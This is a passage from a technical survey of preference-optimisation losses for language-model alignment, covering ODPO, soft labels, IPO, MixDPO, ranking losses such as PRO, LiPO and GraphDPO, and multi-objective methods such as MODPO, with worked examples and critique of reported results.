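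A larger offset gives a pair more weight in the update and keeps that weight high until the gap is wider. The weight is σ(δ − g), where δ is the offset and g is the gap, so a pair with an offset of 1.10 starts at 0.75 instead of DPO's 0.50. Amini and colleagues describe the loss as requiring a gap larger than the offset, but the weight is still 0.50 when the gap equals δ, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. ODPO therefore changes the relative influence of pairs without setting a finite target for any pair's gap.

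ODPO's clearest gains came when a classifier supplied the scores and data was scarce. With 8,000 or 9,000 toxicity comparisons, it cut the toxicity of a small model's text by almost half, while DPO barely changed it. With 10,000 comparisons, DPO came closer to ODPO's result. The evidence from human ratings is weaker. On 100 Reddit posts, ODPO's summaries beat DPO's in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. With so few posts, only the 62% result clearly differs from 50%.

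Khorasani and colleagues reran ODPO on HelpSteer3-Preference with two Llama models and two sets of prompts. A reward model scored ODPO's responses higher than DPO's in 51.4% to 55.5% of comparisons, and three of the four confidence intervals included 50%. They used one random seed and didn't fully retune the older methods. Their own method adds length normalisation and a per-prompt scale, learned from five extra training runs, that changes how sensitive the loss is around the offset. With the larger model, it beat DPO 65.3% of the time on 800 prompts, compared with 56.6% when they fixed the scale at one.

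They also tested whether stated strength predicts agreement. When two annotators had picked the same response with an average strength above 1.5 on the three-point scale, the third always agreed with them. When the average was 1.5 or lower, the third agreed 96% of the time. But HelpSteer3-Preference keeps only judgements within two points of each other and has no zero. An average above 1.5 means at least one annotator answered 2 or 3, which rules out a judgement on the opposite side, so the filter alone can produce the perfect agreement. The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where strong preferences recurred more often than slight ones, are better evidence that strength carries information.

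### Soft labels and finite targets

A soft label, q, is the estimated probability that one response is better, such as 0.7 if seven of ten people chose the medium summary. The usual way to train on it is cross-entropy, which mixes the losses for the two possible winners:

L = −q · log σ(g) − (1 − q) · log σ(−g)

This loss is lowest when σ(g) = q, where the gap g is log(q / (1 − q)). For a label of 0.7, that gap is 0.85. If the gap grows larger, training reduces it. DPO has the same average loss when all ten votes are stored as separate records, so soft labels add nothing to DPO when the training data already includes every vote.

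*Label smoothing* uses the same formula without votes. The developer assumes that a fixed share of labels is wrong, say 10%, and changes every label from 1 to 0.9, which limits the target to 2.20. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared label smoothing with ordinary DPO on three small models and seven benchmarks. The smoothed version won less than half the time in 18 of the 21 tests.

Smoothing treats a close call and an obvious win alike. PLC-DPO instead estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or a tie by comparing the policy's current gap with its recent average. It then mixes a normal DPO loss, a reversed one and one that pulls the gap towards zero. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it beat DPO 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. However, the label estimates come from the policy itself, so PLC-DPO may reverse a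 reader's sincere but unusual preference.

Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, propose a different loss. They replace the probabilities of the winner and loser with weighted geometric averages of the two, which reduces to multiplying the gap by 2q − 1:

L = −log σ((2q − 1) · g)

For a label of 0.7, the multiplier is 0.4, and at the start of training the geometric loss has the same gradient with respect to the gap as cross-entropy. Cross-entropy stops increasing the gap at 0.85, while the geometric loss keeps increasing it, with a shrinking gradient and no finite target. At q = 0.5, cross-entropy moves any gap back to zero, while the geometric loss gets no gradient from the pair.

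In the experiments, PaLM 2-L, a Google model, supplied the soft labels and judged the results. On plans for everyday tasks, responses beat GPT-4's 66% of the time with DPO, 36% with cross-entropy and 72% with the geometric version. But cross-entropy was the best on average at predicting which of two plans the judge preferred. Furuta and colleagues explain that a policy can match preference probabilities and still write poor text. If the reference policy often produces a mediocre response, a modest gap may leave that response the most likely one, and their models always generated the most likely next word.

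*Identity preference optimisation* (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the target finite even for hard labels. It maximises a response's chance of winning, where DPO maximises a reward, and it keeps the same KL penalty. Suppose the medium summary always beats the short one, and the opponent is equally likely to be either summary. Medium then wins 75% of the time, counting a contest with itself as a coin flip, and short wins 25%. This difference of 0.5 takes the place of a difference in reward, so the best policy has an implicit reward gap of 0.5. The loss is the squared distance from that target:

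L = (g/β − 1/(2β))²

Furuta and colleagues write IPO with β already included in the gap, so the target becomes 1/(2β). For a soft label q, the target is (2q − 1)/(2β), so a label of 0.7 gives a target gap of 0.2 when β = 1.

IPO's target stays bounded because a chance of winning can't exceed 1. DPO has no such limit because it infers rewards from probabilities, and a probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in reward. Bounding the target didn't consistently improve results. On helpfulness prompts, IPO beat PaLM 2-L's responses 91% of the time and DPO 86%. On the everyday plans, the figures were 56% for IPO and 83% for DPO.

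### Letting strength vary

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, start from β's second role in DPO's loss. Besides controlling closeness to the reference policy, it sets how sharply choices follow differences between responses. MixDPO replaces it with a random sensitivity, κ, and averages the predicted probability over κ's distribution. If s = g/β is the gap before multiplication by β, the loss is

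L = −log E[σ(κ · s)]

When κ always equals β, this is ordinary DPO. Otherwise, training jointly fits the policy and a log-normal or gamma distribution for κ.

Suppose κ is 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. At s = 4, DPO with β = 0.5 predicts that the winner is chosen 88% of the time, and MixDPO predicts 79%. If the label contradicts a gap of this size, DPO's loss is 2.13 and MixDPO's is 1.54. The mixture therefore penalises such labels less, although its loss still falls as the gap in favour of the labelled winner grows. It doesn't identify which pairs are close, because every record uses the same distribution of κ.

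MixDPO's best result came on PRISM, a dataset in which people from many backgrounds rate conversations. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO beat the fine-tuned model it started from in 51.1% of comparisons, and the gamma version of MixDPO did so in 62.3%. A fuller table in the paper's appendix gives 58.7% and 64.0% for the same setting, which cuts the gain from 11.2 points to 5.3. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the gamma version won only 58.2% of comparisons, against DPO's 69.3%. In the main results, the log-normal version improved on DPO on both datasets. When Khorasani and colleagues reran that version on HelpSteer3-Preference, it won 48.1% to 50.0% of comparisons with DPO. That dataset excludes much of the disagreement that MixDPO is meant to model.

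### One pair under each loss

The table shows each loss's target for the medium and short summaries, with β = 0.5. The reference policy's odds are 1.5 to 1 in favour of the medium summary.

| Feedback | Loss | Gap it aims at | Odds of medium to short at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium wins | DPO | No limit | No limit |
| Medium wins, smoothed to 0.9 | Cross-entropy | 2.20 | 122 to 1 |
| Medium wins | IPO | 0.50 | 4.1 to 1 |
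| Medium wins, offset 1.10 | ODPO | No limit; the initial pull is 1.5 times DPO's | No limit |
| Label of 0.7 | Cross-entropy | 0.85 | 8.2 to 1 |
| Label of 0.7 | Geometric averaging | No limit; the initial pull is 0.4 times DPO's | No limit |
| Label of 0.7 | IPO | 0.20 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Tie | Rao–Kupper or Davidson | 0 | 1.5 to 1 |

A policy that fits a 70/30 vote perfectly can write the majority's choice almost every time, even though the target is finite. At β = 0.1, the cross-entropy target for a label of 0.7 is still 0.85, but the odds of the policy writing the majority's summary rather than the other become about 7,200 to 1.

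### What a 70/30 vote means

Win–loss labels don't show the source of disagreement, so a label of 0.7 can mean that all readers mildly prefer one summary, or that seven in ten always choose it and the rest always reject it. Every loss for soft labels treats these two cases identically. A policy that always writes that summary gives every reader the one they slightly prefer in the first case, but in the second it gives three readers in ten the one they always reject.

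Even if everyone shares the preference, the vote doesn't determine its strength. Khorasani and colleagues point out that doubling both the difference in reward and the noise leaves the probability of either choice unchanged. A 70% vote could reflect a difference of 0.85 with ordinary noise or 1.69 with twice as much. They prove that several comparisons for the same prompt can separate the difference in reward from the noise under certain conditions, if the offsets are known in units of reward. Leaving aside comparisons of a response with itself, only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3-Preference met those conditions, and none did in HelpSteer2.

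MixDPO doesn't distinguish a mild preference from a split. Its κ is always positive, so under the model people can differ in how strongly they favour the better response but not in which response they consider better. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A minority that firmly preferred the other response would look like a set of low-sensitivity choices, and the variance of κ, which they interpret as variation in preference strength, could include disagreement about which response is better.

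Asking readers how strongly they prefer one response helps only if the developer keeps the individual answers. If, on a scale from −3 to 3, seven readers say the medium summary is much better (3) and three say the short one is much better (−3), the average is 1.2. If all ten say the medium summary is slightly better (1), the average is 1.0. ODPO with offsets based on these averages would push harder for the medium summary when readers are divided than when they all agree.

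## Rankings of several responses and partial orders

DPO and its variants for ties and preference strength train on two responses at a time, but developers often have more than two responses to a prompt. A model can easily write eight summaries of an article, and an annotator who has read the article once can rank several of them. A complete ranking of eight summaries implies 28 pairs, but developers who use DPO commonly keep only the pair of the best and the worst. Several newer losses use more of the ranking, and some accept feedback that leaves certain responses unranked.

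### Pairs, lists and sets

Suppose an annotator ranks the three summaries medium ≻ short ≻ long, and let r_m, r_s and r_l be their implicit rewards. A developer can add up the DPO loss over every pair in the ranking:

L = −log σ(r_m − r_s) − log σ(r_m − r_l) − log σ(r_s − r_l)

This all-pairs loss keeps the whole order, but it counts one annotator's ranking as three separate judgements. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the list's length. If the developer stores each pair as a separate training record, the model processes the same response many times.

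Song and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model instead in *Preference Ranking Optimization* (2024), or PRO:

L = −log [exp(r_m) / (exp(r_m) + exp(r_s) + exp(r_l))] − log [exp(r_s) / (exp(r_s) + exp(r_l))]

Each term covers one choice in the series, and the model processes each summary only once. PRO requires a strict order, so developers have to break any ties in their data arbitrarily.

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, keep less of the ranking. Their method, MPO, splits the responses into an accepted set and a rejected set. If the medium and short summaries are accepted and the long one is rejected, the loss is

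L = −log [(exp(r_m) + exp(r_s)) / (exp(r_m) + exp(r_s) + exp(r_l))]

This loss is the same as DPO's when each set contains one response. With larger sets, it doesn't use the order of responses within each set. When models generated their own training data, Gupta and colleagues took five responses per prompt, accepted the top two, rejected the bottom two and dropped the middle one.

MPO's loss depends on a sum, so a single response with a high implicit reward can make it low. Suppose that partway through training the implicit rewards are 4 for the medium summary, −2 for the short one and 0 for the long one. The policy ranks the best summary first but has the other two in the wrong order.

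| Loss | What it uses from the ranking | Loss at these rewards |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | medium ≻ long | 0.02 |
| First Plackett–Luce term only | medium is the best of three | 0.02 |
| MPO | medium and short together against long | 0.02 |
| All pairs | all three pairs | 2.15 |
| Plackett–Luce (PRO) | the complete order | 2.15 |

MPO still pushes the short summary up, but very weakly, because the medium summary's share of the sum is about 400 times as large. That may not matter if the policy only has to write one good summary, but it matters more if the aim is to keep several acceptable kinds of answer available.

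Gupta and colleagues tested MPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions on which a judge model compares a policy's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled score adjusts the win rate for answer length. With a Llama-3 8B base model and a fixed set of responses, that score was 16.9% for DPO and 18.4% for MPO. A weighted version of MPO, which gives more influence to responses whose scores are far from the prompt's average, reached 20.1%.

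The gap was much wider when an instruction-tuned Llama-3 model wrote its own training responses, with MPO at 49.0% and DPO at 40.3%. But the DPO figure comes from an earlier paper, so differences in training data may explain part of the gap. Each MPO step takes longer than a DPO step because it covers more responses. MPO still performed better than DPO on a Mistral model when both had equal training time.

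### Adding scores to the ranking

Neither PRO nor the all-pairs loss uses the distance between one response and the next. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, illustrate the problem with two lists of scores: 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both lists have the same order, so both losses treat them identically. The method that Liu, Qin and colleagues recommend, LiPO-λ, multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by a weight:

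weight = |G_i − G_j| · |1/log(1 + p_i) − 1/log(1 + p_j)|, where G_i = 2^ψ_i − 1

Here ψ_i is the score of response i, from 0 to 1, and p_i is its current position when the policy's implicit rewards sort the list. The first factor depends on the scores. For the top and bottom responses it is 0.98 in the first list and 0.02 in the second, so the widely spaced list counts about 50 times as much. The second factor depends on the positions, so confusing first and second place is weighted nearly three times as heavily as confusing second and third. Pairs with equal scores add nothing to the loss.

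These weights come from research on search engines, where mistakes near the top of the page matter most. Training with them improves discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure of search ranking quality. In *Permutative Preference Alignment* (2025), Zhao, Wang and Yin train on a smooth approximation of a normalised version of this measure.

To test the losses, Liu and colleagues had a 770-million-parameter model write eight responses to each prompt. A larger model compared every pair, and each response's score was its Borda score within the list, so it depended on the other responses in the list. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length, but a developer only has to run them once, before training.

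An AI judge preferred LiPO-λ's Reddit summaries to the target summaries 68.3% of the time, compared with 67.1% for both the all-pairs and the Plackett–Luce versions of DPO. On dialogue prompts, the rates were 47.9% for LiPO-λ, 44.8% for all pairs and 43.3% for Plackett–Luce. When human raters picked the best of three summaries, one from each method, they chose LiPO-λ 40% of the time, all pairs 19% and Plackett–Luce 16%. For dialogue, the split was 27%, 20% and 20%. The Plackett–Luce loss was therefore no better than treating the list as separate pairs.

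The case for LiPO-λ is weaker when people rank responses without scoring them. Liu and colleagues tested it on OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people ranked three responses to each prompt. The method assigned scores of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17 to first, second and third place, however close the responses were. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons and all-pairs DPO won 25.5%, a difference of two or three of the 155 test prompts.

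### Picking the best few

Ranking five long responses is hard work, but an annotator can often pick out the best one or two. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, propose Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), a family of losses for such answers. If the annotator picks a winner w from a set, the best-of-set loss is the first step of Plackett–Luce:

L = −log [exp(r_w) / Σ exp(r_i)], summing over the whole set

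For a top-k answer, the loss adds a similar term for each choice from the second to the kth. The remaining responses are all worse than the kth but have no order among themselves, so a top-k answer is a simple partial order.

Under these losses, the chance of each choice depends on the size of the reward gaps. Tang and Feng also derive losses from a Mallows model, which uses only rank positions. It assumes each prompt has one central ranking, with people's rankings scattered around it. Each extra unit of distance from the central ranking multiplies a ranking's probability by φ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the amount of scatter.

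With Tang and Feng's distance measure, the chance of choosing a response from a set is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of responses in the set that the central ranking places above that response. If φ is 0.5 and the central ranking is medium ≻ short ≻ long, people pick the medium summary 57% of the time, the short one 29% and the long one 14%. In any pair, the higher-ranked summary wins 67% of the time. Unlike Bradley–Terry, a Mallows model doesn't require log-odds to add up, but it can't represent one pair as closer than another.

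The resulting loss counts the responses whose implicit reward is higher than the winner's and multiplies the count by −log φ. A count changes in jumps and gives no gradient, so Tang and Feng replace each jump with a logistic curve:

L = −log φ · Σ σ(r_i − r_w), summing over the other responses

For a top-2 answer from five responses, the loss inside the brackets becomes 4σ(r_2 − r_1) plus σ(r_j − r_2) for each of the other three responses j. The factor of 4 gives the order of the top two the most weight.

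The smoothing makes the training loss depend on the size of the reward gap as well as the order. If the winner's reward is 4 below a competitor's, DPO's update has a weight of 0.98, close to its maximum. The Mallows update instead scales with the slope of the logistic curve, which is only 0.02 at that gap, compared with 0.25 when the rewards are equal. Mallows training therefore barely changes the policy on pairs where it strongly disagrees with the label, which helps if the label is a mistake but slows learning if the label is right.

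Tang and Feng estimate φ from how uncertain the language model is about its next word, not from disagreement between annotators. A prompt on which the model is confident gets more weight, even if readers would disagree about the responses.

In the main experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the trained policies.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Training time (hours) |
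|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 41.2% | 40.2% | 1.5 |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 33.0% | 38.5% | 11.5 |
| Best of five | 41.3% | 48.1% | 3.5 |
| Top two of five | 40.1% | 47.7% | 3.5 |
| Mallows, best against worst | 39.3% | 48.7% | 1.5 |
| Mallows, best of five | 39.2% | 51.2% | 3.5 |
| Mallows, top two of five | 42.0% | 53.0% | 3.5 |

Mallows top-2 beats DPO by 12.8 points on the raw score. About two-thirds of that gain comes from the loss rather than the richer feedback, since it appears even when the Mallows loss uses the same single pair as DPO. The lead shrinks to 0.7 points when length is controlled, which suggests that much of the raw gain came with longer answers.

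The results elsewhere are mixed. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical prompts, Mallows top-2 scored 37.2% and DPO 32.6%. When GPT-5-mini judged the same benchmark, the two methods scored 25.8% and 25.9%. On AlpacaEval 2 with length controlled, Mallows top-2 scored higher than DPO on Mistral-7B (29.6% to 23.3%) but lower on Gemma-2-9B (55.6% to 58.0%).

Different baselines may explain why using all pairs did poorly for Tang and Feng, while DPO improved in *LiPO* when it used every pair in a longer list. LiPO's shortest lists held two sampled responses, while Tang and Feng's single pair was the best and worst of five, a much sharper contrast. Ranking the top two of five responses implies seven pairs, so the all-pairs run also trained on seven times as many records, which may have pushed the policy too far.

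Tang and Feng found no benefit from longer rankings. The raw score for the Mallows loss was 53.0% with the top two responses, 52.6% with the top three and 51.1% with all five in order. These differences are within sampling error. Tang and Feng suggest that lower-ranked responses are harder to tell apart, so ordering them adds noise. A reward model produced all the rankings, so it is uncertain whether this holds for people.

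### Preference graphs

In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu and colleagues, a different team from LiPO's, represent the feedback on a prompt as a graph. Each response is a point, and an arrow runs from i to j if i is preferred to j. For every response that beats at least one other, their method, GraphDPO, computes

ℓ_i = −log [exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + Σ exp(r_j))], summing over the responses j that i beats

and then averages these terms. If there are two responses and one arrow, this is DPO's loss. For a complete order, it is the Plackett–Luce loss divided by the number of terms. GraphDPO differs from both when arrows are missing. If the medium and short summaries both beat the long one and are tied with each other, each has its own term against the long one, and no term compares the two. At the rewards of 4, −2 and 0 used above, this gives a loss of 1.07, compared with MPO's 0.02. GraphDPO therefore pushes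 hard to raise the short summary, which MPO almost ignores.

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with four billion parameters on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and programming problems (APPS). The policy generated eight responses to each prompt during training, and a program scored them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Loss | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
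|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| PRO | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| MPO | 90.0 | 84.5 | 67.7 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |
| GraphDPO with reference solutions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 73.8 |

In the last row, each graph also includes a verified solution, ranked above all worse responses. Without these solutions, GraphDPO leads LiPO by 4.0 points on APPS.

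Part of GraphDPO's advantage over PRO comes from not ranking tied responses. PRO has to put several correct answers in an arbitrary order. A comparison with only two responses per prompt isolates this effect, because the two losses then differ only when the responses tie. GraphDPO scored 88.8% on GSM8K and PRO scored 86.7%, in one run each. Ties can't explain GraphDPO's lead over LiPO in the same way, since LiPO-λ as published also skips pairs with equal scores. The remaining difference could come from how the losses weight their comparisons or from how well each method was tuned.

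The graphs in these experiments were simple. Liu and colleagues sorted the responses into layers, with every response beating everything in the layers below. On GSM8K and MATH-500, an answer is either right or wrong, so no graph has more than two layers. On APPS, programs are scored by the fraction of tests they pass, which allows up to eleven layers. But when they sampled eight programs from the base model for each of 400 prompts, only 47% of prompts had at least two layers, and 17.8% had at least three. For the other 53%, all eight programs scored the same, so the loss had no pairs to compare.

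Liu and colleagues report that GraphDPO improved on the base model by 16.8 points on APPS prompts with two layers, 25.9 with three and 36.2 with four or more. They attribute the trend to the richer graphs, but the last group has only 13 prompts, and the 329 prompts in the "two layers" group must include those with one layer. The model can't improve on a prompt for which every program already passes, so including such prompts would lower that group's average. The comparison with the base model also doesn't show whether another loss would improve most on the prompts with several layers too.

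Layers also fail to represent some partial orders, because a set of layers is a ranking with ties. If medium ≻ long is the only recorded preference, a short summary placed in the medium one's layer ranks above the long one, and a short summary placed in the long one's layer ranks below the medium one. As with a single score, every position adds a comparison that nobody made. Putting two incomparable responses in the same layer removes the gradient between them, but it also fixes how each compares with every other layer. The APPS graphs have the same limit, because a program that passes six tests ranks above one that passes four different tests, although neither passes everything the other does.

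The loss doesn't need layers. If the only arrow runs from the medium summary to the long one, the short summary has no effect and the loss is ordinary DPO on the other two. The layered version needs less computation on long lists, but Liu and colleagues note that for about eight responses even the slower calculation takes negligible time compared with running the language model. They leave graphs without layers, and noisy human preferences, to future work. People who disagree could also produce a cyclic majority, which GraphDPO can't currently accept because its arrows must not form a loop.

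### When similar responses split the vote

Best-of-set and Plackett–Luce losses assume *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two responses stays the same whatever other responses are available. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that people's choices between texts violate this assumption because a text can have near-copies.

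Suppose 60% of readers prefer a long summary and 40% prefer a short one. From their choices between one of each, DPO learns an implicit reward that is 0.41 higher for the long one. Now add a second long summary with the same content in different words. Readers who prefer a long summary split evenly between the two, so each long summary gets 30% of the choices and the short one gets 40%. The best-of-set loss fits these shares exactly by giving the short summary a reward 0.29 higher than either long one. Adding a near-copy has therefore reversed the order of the rewards, although no reader's preference between long and short has changed.

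Xu and colleagues prove that DPO can fail in this way for any set size of three or more, in a model with two kinds of response and two kinds of reader. The majority's favourite kind loses if its share of the votes is smaller than the average share of places it fills in sets that contain both kinds. In a pair with one of each kind, each fills half the places, so the majority's favourite wins. If a reference policy writes long summaries 80% of the time and readers see four summaries at once, long ones fill 66% of the places in mixed sets on average, so they would lose even with 60% of the votes. A reference policy that already leans towards what most readers want can therefore cause the failure.

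In the proof, the policy ends up writing only what the minority wants. This extreme result depends on the penalty for leaving the reference policy shrinking as the dataset grows. With β fixed at 0.5, the odds of the short summary against either long one in the three-summary example would rise by a factor of 1.8.

Xu and colleagues also produced the failure in a real reward model. GPT-3.5 wrote brief answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and GPT-4 wrote more detailed ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who chose a detailed answer about 70% of the time. The reward model trained on pairs almost always scored detailed answers higher. The researchers then trained it on sets of one brief answer and three detailed ones. The annotators still chose a detailed answer about 70% of the time, but each detailed answer received only about 23% of the choices, and the reward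 model now tended to score the brief answer higher. Its accuracy on new pairs fell from around 70% to below 50%. The experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators, so it doesn't show how often this would happen with real feedback.

Xu and colleagues mention converting each choice into pairs as a possible remedy, but the pairs a choice implies don't help in the three-summary example. A reader who picks one long summary ranks only that one above the short summary, while a reader who picks the short summary ranks it above both long ones. In each long–short pair, the short summary then wins 40 times for every 30 losses, which gives the same wrong gap of 0.29. The Mallows best-of-set loss doesn't assume IIA, but it too compares only the winner with the rest and favours the short summary.

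Complete rankings would fix this example. Readers who want a long summary would place both long ones above the short one, so each long–short pair would split 60 to 40. The all-pairs loss would then recover the correct gap of 0.41, and the Plackett–Luce loss would also put the long summaries first, with a gap of 0.69. So when people supply the feedback, the lower places in a ranking may be worth collecting, even though Tang and Feng gained nothing from using them. Their experiments couldn't show this benefit because a reward model that scores each response separately gives near-copies similar scores, so the near-copies don't split the vote.

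## Several criteria that rank the same responses differently

The same judge can rank the three summaries one way for helpfulness and the opposite way for honesty. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset that records such judgements separately. It has 63,967 prompts, each with responses from four models drawn from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored every response from one to five on instruction following, truthfulness (getting the facts right), honesty (admitting uncertainty) and helpfulness.

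Suppose the article reports an early medical trial. The long summary covers every point but presents tentative findings as settled, while the short one says little except that the result is uncertain.

| Summary | Helpfulness | Honesty | Equal weights | 80% helpfulness | 80% honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Medium | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Long | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 2.6 |

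No single score can reproduce two conflicting rankings, so a weighted average is a compromise that depends on the weights. The medium summary scores highest if helpfulness gets between one third and two thirds of the weight, the short one scores highest below that range, and the long one above it. A dataset that stores only the plain average hides the choice of weights. Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. If every summary had an honesty score of 4 or 5, the average would mostly follow helpfulness, because helpfulness scores vary more.

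Averaging can still predict overall preference well. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on averaged criterion scores and another on a single overall score from GPT-4. Across four datasets, the model trained on averages predicted human choices correctly 71.0% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the other. GPT-4 scored the four responses side by side on the criteria but one at a time for the overall score, which may explain the difference. Later work such as *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) also uses the plain average to measure quality.

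### Putting the weights into DPO's loss

Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO) makes the weights explicit. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, start from the weighted sum of two hidden rewards, here for helpfulness and honesty, with weights that add up to one. DPO's formula for the best policy applies to this sum as it does to any reward:

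w_help · r_help + w_hon · r_hon = β · log(π / π_ref) + β · log Z(x)

Solving for the helpfulness reward gives

r_help = [β · log(π / π_ref) + β · log Z(x) − w_hon · r_hon] / w_help

The helpfulness labels follow a Bradley–Terry model, so Z(x) cancels as it does in DPO. For a pair with a helpfulness winner and loser, the loss is

L = −log σ((g − w_hon · Δ_hon) / w_help)

Here g is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, as before, and Δ_hon is the winner's honesty reward minus the loser's. Δ_hon comes from a separate reward model trained beforehand on honesty judgements. When helpfulness has all the weight, this is ordinary DPO. Otherwise Δ_hon acts as a margin, like the offset in ODPO, but it comes from a different criterion and can be positive or negative.

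Suppose annotators judge the long summary more helpful than the medium one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a helpfulness gap of 1, and the honesty model scores the long one 2 points lower. The table uses β = 0.5 and the toy reference policy. The "pull" is how strongly one label moves the gap at the start of training.

| Weights: helpfulness / honesty | Pull of a "long is more helpful" label | Pull of a "medium is more helpful" label | Gap it aims at, long minus medium | Odds at that gap |
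|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 (DPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 12 to 1 for long |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.4 | 3.7 to 1 for long |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.002 | 5.0 | −1.4 | 9.9 to 1 for medium |

The target gap is the weighted sum of the two reward gaps. In the last row it is 0.2 · 1 − 0.8 · 2 = −1.4, so the policy learns to prefer the medium summary even though the labels it is trained on mostly favour the long one.

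This reversal depends on the minority of labels that favour the medium summary. If the pair has only one label and it favours the long summary, the loss always pushes the gap towards the long one, though with a weight of 0.8 on honesty the push is almost zero. The policy then has to learn honesty from pairs in which the more helpful response is also the more honest one, where the push is about 5 when the honesty gap is 2. Since most preference data has one label per pair, MODPO with a high honesty weight learns very little from pairs on which the criteria conflict, and mostly from those on which they agree.

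A simpler alternative, *loss weighting*, trains on both sets of labels and multiplies each DPO loss by its criterion's weight. When the two labels for a pair conflict, this is the cross-entropy loss for a soft label, with the weight replacing the vote share. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.8, the target gap is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, no matter how much more helpful the long summary is or how much the two summaries differ in honesty. MODPO, by contrast, uses the size of the honesty gap.

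Zhou and colleagues tested both on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels for responses to risky prompts. They trained models at six weightings, from harmlessness only to helpfulness only. When two existing reward models supplied the labels and graded the results, MODPO gave better combinations of the two criteria than loss weighting. It did at least as well as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, with higher helpfulness and slightly lower harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning easily learns to be harmless in a trivial way, by refusing. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning.

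They also trained models to answer questions from a supplied passage, balancing people's overall preference against relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. MODPO again beat reinforcement learning, but the same reward models guided training and scored the answers, and no people judged the results in either task. With a high weight on accuracy, some models learned to copy from the passage, which avoids factual errors without answering the question any better.

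### What a weighted sum can reach

One response or policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of responses or policies that no other dominates. If all the weights are positive, any option that maximises a weighted sum of the criteria is on the front, because improving one criterion without worsening the others would raise the sum. If a criterion has zero weight, the maximiser may not be on the front, because that criterion might be improved without worsening the others.

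A weighted sum can't select every response on the front. Suppose the medium summary scored 3 on both criteria instead of 4. It would still be on the front, because each of the other summaries is worse on one criterion. But its weighted score would always be 3, and at every weighting either the short or the long summary would score at least 3.5. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives this weakness of fixed weights as its reason for adjusting the weights during reinforcement learning.

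The weakness of fixed weights is smaller for policies than for single responses, because a policy can mix responses. A policy that writes the short and long summaries equally often averages 3.5 on both criteria, which beats always writing the medium one. If a policy can give any probability to any response, the averages it can reach form a convex set, and every point on the front of a convex set maximises some weighted sum. A real network may not be able to represent every mixture, so its front can still have parts that fixed weights miss. Each reader also gets only one summary, so despite the good average, the mixed policy gives half the readers an unhelpful summary and half an overconfident one.

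*MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) avoids lopsided responses by changing how DPO's training pairs are chosen. For each turn in a conversation, a model writes eight candidates and a judge scores them on two criteria. The candidates are ranked by the lower of their two scores, and the top one becomes the winner and the bottom one the loser. A medium summary with two 3s therefore beats both of the others, whose lower score is 2.

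In emotional-support conversations, training raised the score for practical progress from 0.53 to 0.72 and the score for emotional quality from 0.47 to 0.71, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of the lower score on each turn rose from 0.37 to 0.64. In price negotiations, that average rose from 0.58 to 0.66. These figures compare the trained models with the models they started from, so they don't show how much the selection rule contributed. DPO on pairs chosen by the average of the two scores might also have improved both criteria. The same judge model chose the pairs and graded the results. The rule also assumes that a 3 for helpfulness is as bad as a 3 for honesty, and it still reduces the two rankings to one.

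### Safety first

Developers may want one criterion to take strict priority, so that no gain in helpfulness can make up for a loss of safety. With whole-number scores from one to five, a weight above 0.8 on safety achieves this, because one point of safety then outweighs the largest possible difference in helpfulness. Reward models give continuous scores, so a large gain in helpfulness can outweigh a sufficiently small loss of safety, however high the weight on safety.

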